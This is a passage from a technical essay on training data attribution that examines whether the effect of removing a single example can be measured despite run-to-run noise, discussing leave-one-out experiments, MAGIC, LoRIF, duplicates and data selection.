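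Estimating average effects by averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds may take many runs, because the rankings that Lee and colleagues compared across runs were almost uncorrelated. If scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.05, c is 19, and it takes about 81 runs for the average to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the long-run mean. Even if the scores for each run were exact, each run would need a separate differentiation for every test input.

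## Whether the influence of a single example can be recovered

The claim that researchers can recover the influence of a single training example, despite the noise between runs, depends on four premises:

1. The data and the training recipe fix a distribution of trained models.
2. Removing one example shifts that distribution.
3. An attribution method can predict the shift without retraining for every example.
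4. The shift answers the question people ask about the example.

### What counts as the recipe

The data and training recipe define a distribution over trained models only once someone decides which parts of training are random. A company that always fine-tunes the same pretrained model may vary only the order of its fine-tuning data. A researcher who studies fine-tuning in general would also vary the pretrained model. If an example's effect is consistent across data orders for the company's model but differs between pretrained models, its influence will look reliable to the company and noisy to the researcher.

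Removing an example can also change the number of training steps. Suppose a recipe makes 20 passes over 961 examples in batches of 32. Each pass takes 31 steps, the last on a single example. Removing any one example leaves 30 batches per pass, so the run takes 600 steps instead of 620. If the test loss is still falling by 0.0001 per step, the shorter run adds 0.002 to every removal effect. The ranking stays the same, but a slightly harmful example can look helpful. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid this by keeping the number of steps fixed.

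Because of these choices, an influence score is incomplete without a description of the training recipe, though they don't refute the premise. If the recipe fixes every source of randomness, the distribution puts all its probability on one model, and the Wasserstein influence is the absolute value of the removal effect.

An example's influence is harder to recover when a model collects its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes replay, which keeps all later data fixed, from letting the altered learner collect new data. In one example, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, and an early observation has a positive effect under one definition and a negative effect under the other. The paper also proves that replay effects don't, in general, determine the effect with new data, even if they are known for every possible continuation. The training recipe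 still defines a distribution of trained models if it includes the environment, but the log of a finished run may not contain enough information to estimate how that distribution would change.

### Small shifts and duplicates

An example used in even one training step will usually change the final parameters, so the second premise is rarely strictly false, but the change may be tiny. Lee and colleagues removed random sets of 1% of the text blocks from short stretches of language-model training. For their larger model, the resulting changes in held-out loss had a standard deviation of 0.08% of that loss in the first stretch and about 1.1% in the third. If each set had contained 100 blocks with independent effects, a single block's effect would typically have been a tenth as large as the set's.

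Removing a duplicated example can leave the distribution of the loss unchanged. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a document that states a fact, and one copy is enough for the model to learn it. The loss on a question about the fact then has the same distribution with one copy as with two.

| Removed | Distribution of the loss | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence | Gaussian influence μ |
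|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N(0.50, 0.10²) | | | | |
| Copy A | N(0.50, 0.10²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy B | N(0.50, 0.10²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copies | N(0.90, 0.10²) | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 4 |

Each copy has zero influence under every distributional definition, because any sensible measure of the difference between two identical distributions is zero. More training runs would only confirm this. Zero is the correct prediction of what happens if someone deletes one copy, but it doesn't show where the model learned the fact.

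The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, gives a different answer because it averages each copy's contribution over all the orders in which the data could arrive. Whichever copy comes first lowers the loss by 0.40 and the other adds nothing, so each gets credit for 0.20. That seems fair, but it would mislead someone planning to delete only one copy. A Bayesian posterior also gives each copy some influence, because it counts them as separate evidence, whether or not repeated training does.

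Removing examples in pairs would reveal duplicates, but a dataset of a million examples has about 500 billion pairs. It is more practical to group near-identical documents first and measure the influence of each group. Paraphrases are harder to group than exact copies, so a widely repeated fact may have no single document with a measurable effect.

### Leave-one-out with hundreds of seeds

The most direct evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing one example comes from an experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues on UCI Concrete. They removed single training examples, retrained a network (three hidden layers of 128 units) with many seeds, and recorded each retrained network's output for one fixed test input. They then predicted those outputs by applying unrolled differentiation to networks trained on all the data. The two sets of networks used independent seeds, so individual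 networks could not be paired across the sets.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". When they compared individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. They then averaged over seeds and compared the mean prediction for each removed example with the mean actual output, and the correlation approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

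The two correlations are consistent. Vary and colleagues' formula relates a measured correlation to λ, the ratio of training noise to true variation. If a perfect method reached a correlation of 0.9 with 300 seeds, λ would be about 70, and the correlation for a single run would be 0.12. Noise in the predictions would lower it further, so a near-zero correlation between individual runs doesn't show that the method has failed.

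The experiment covers only one test input and one small dataset, and the correlation tests only the means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also describe the methods as approximating the leave-one-out distribution well, but this is weak evidence on its own. The distributions with and without one example are nearly identical, so a method that predicted no change would also come close. The correlation between means is more informative, because a method scores well only if it distinguishes between the removed examples.

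The experiment also used unrolled differentiation. On their conference poster, Mlodozeniec and colleagues claim more broadly that influence functions can predict the effect of leaving out a single example, and that they underperformed in earlier work because researchers used too few samples. This is plausible, since the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training on a smaller network. But even if that correlation and the 0.9 correlation between unrolled differentiation and retraining applied to the same set of removals, the correlation between influence functions and retraining could be as low as 0.62.

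### How far the result extends to larger models

UCI Concrete has only about 930 training examples, and one example usually has less effect in a larger dataset. If the effects of examples are additive, λ for removing one example is N/4 times λ for removing random halves of the data. The table applies this factor to the ratios that Vary and colleagues measured, treating them as values for random halves. It gives the number of unmatched runs per removed example that a perfect method would need to reach a correlation of 0.9.

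| Setting | Training examples | λ for one example | Runs per removed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Concrete, assuming 300 runs | about 930 | 70 | 300 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 4,608 | 450 | 1,900 |
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 43,000 | 183,000 |

The size of the GPT-2 dataset comes from *MAGIC*, so that row is only a rough guide. Vary and colleagues' correction for training noise wouldn't help much in these cases. With two runs per removed CIFAR-10 image, it would subtract a noise variance about 21,000 times the variance of the true effects, so a tiny error in estimating the noise would hide the true effects. The algorithm reports a score of 0 if the subtraction gives zero or a negative number, which would happen about half the time.

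Direct evidence on language models is scarce. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* used 50 matched seeds and a dataset about the size of UCI Concrete, and gave a mean rank correlation of 0.40. The gap between 0.40 and 0.90 could reflect a less accurate method, a noisier reference or both. Correlating the effects measured in each half of the seeds would help separate these explanations. If that correlation were 0.2, even a perfect method would be expected to score only about 0.58, and LoRIF's score after correcting for noise would be about 0.69. At a correlation of 0.8, noise would explain little of the gap, and the corrected score would be only 0.42.

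Other recent tests on language models remove more data at a time. The Gemma-2B test in *MAGIC*, for example, removed 1% of about 300,000 fine-tuning examples, or about 3,000 at once.

LoRIF can score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. At that scale, its developers used the tail-patch score, which measures how much one more training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of a target text. A high score shows that the examples are relevant to the text, but not what the model would have done without them.

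Estimating a small effect can take far fewer runs than checking the estimate by retraining. Suppose an example's mean effect is 0.001 and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If the predicted shifts vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.002, averaging over 16 models gives a standard error of 0.0005. Retraining would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reach the same precision. The predictions are more precise because each one is a shift from an existing model, which cancels that model's own random variation. They could still be biased, and detecting a bias in predictions this small would again take thousands of runs.

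### Inferring single effects from group tests

Tests on groups provide some evidence about single examples. If a group's effect is the sum of its examples' effects, the linear correlation between a method's scores and the true effects is the same across random subsets of a fixed size as across single examples. This is because the noise in the scores and the true differences between examples accumulate at the same rate as subsets grow. A correlation of 0.96 on subsets would then suggest a correlation of about 0.96 on single examples.

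This inference has two weaknesses. First, a few influential examples can dominate a correlation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples have effects of size about 1, and the other 990 about 0.01. A method that got the 10 right and guessed the signs of the rest would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the true effects.

Second, the effect of removing several examples together may differ from the sum of their individual effects, and a test that removes little data is unlikely to reveal this. If a document appears twice in the training data, both copies are missing from about one subset in 10,000 when 1% of the data is removed at random, and from about a quarter of subsets when half is removed. Removing half the data makes such interactions visible, but the effects are then measured in models trained on much less data than the original model.

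### The owner of one model

For questions about one deployed model, *MAGIC* fixes the seed. The measurement m then depends only on the weights of the training examples, each of which is normally 1. A first-order approximation predicts that removing example k changes the measurement by

$$m(w_k = 0) - m(w_k = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_k}.$$

MAGIC calculates this derivative exactly, up to rounding error, by working backwards through the run:

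1. Calculate the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final parameters and the optimiser's internal state.
2. Go back one training step. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the measurement through that step.
3. Carry the gradient back to the state before the step, and repeat until reaching the start of training.
4. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps.

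In the earlier one-parameter example, with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first of three steps contributes 0.064 to the response, the second 0.08 and the third 0.1. The total is 0.244, the same as the forward recursion gave. Because the calculation gives each step's contribution separately, it also shows when in training an example had its effect.

Storing the state at every training step would take too much space, so MAGIC saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, one test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower.

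The predictions in *MAGIC* were close to the true losses in both size and rank when 1% of the data was removed. They became less accurate as the share removed rose to 20%, as expected of a first-order approximation. Removing one example is a smaller change than removing 1%, which favours the method, but the paper doesn't report tests on single removals.

Many standard training recipes don't meet MAGIC's smoothness condition, under which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the measurement. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't account for data used in those steps. Explaining an existing model also requires its starting parameters and a record of its batches. If its training wasn't smooth, changing the recipe would produce a different model.

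Even an exact measurement of a document's influence in one run is weak evidence of its influence under other seeds. Suppose 45% of models trained with a document repeat a false claim, compared with 40% of models trained without it. Suppose also that removing the document from the deployed model's run would have prevented the claim. Single-model attribution correctly identifies the document as a cause in that run. But if the owner deletes the document and retrains with a new seed, the new model still has a 40% chance of repeating the claim. Lee and colleagues found near-zero correlations between rankings from different runs, which suggests that the difference between influence in one run and influence across seeds matters in practice.

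Distributional scores have some experimental support for choosing data for future runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report on their poster that removing training images for vision transformers worked better when they chose the images by distributional influence than by scores with all randomness fixed. This supports choosing an estimand that fits the decision, at least for removing many images at once.

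### Trusting only low-noise pairs

Nguyen and colleagues' advice to trust scores only for low-noise pairs suits someone who wants to predict the result of a single retraining. In the table of five pairs of runs, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2. Even if the mean effect were known exactly, the difference between a new pair of runs would have the same sign only 58% of the time, assuming normal variation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues and Vary and colleagues treat noise as a sampling problem, which improves the estimate of the mean but doesn't make the next run more predictable.

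The same advice is too strict for choosing data in bulk. Suppose 400 examples each raise the mean loss by 0.001, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. A comparison of one run with a given example and one without it would get the sign of the example's effect right 50.3% of the time, so a low-noise filter would reject all 400. If their effects add up, removing all of them would lower the mean loss by 0.40, and a single pair of runs would show an improvement 99.8% of the time.

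Imperfect estimates can also be useful when applied to many examples. If estimated and true effects are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, removing the 10% of examples with the worst estimates achieves 40% of the improvement that perfect estimates would allow. For a single example chosen at random, the estimate has the right sign only 63% of the time. Such estimates could help a developer filter millions of documents, but they would be poor evidence in a dispute over one document.
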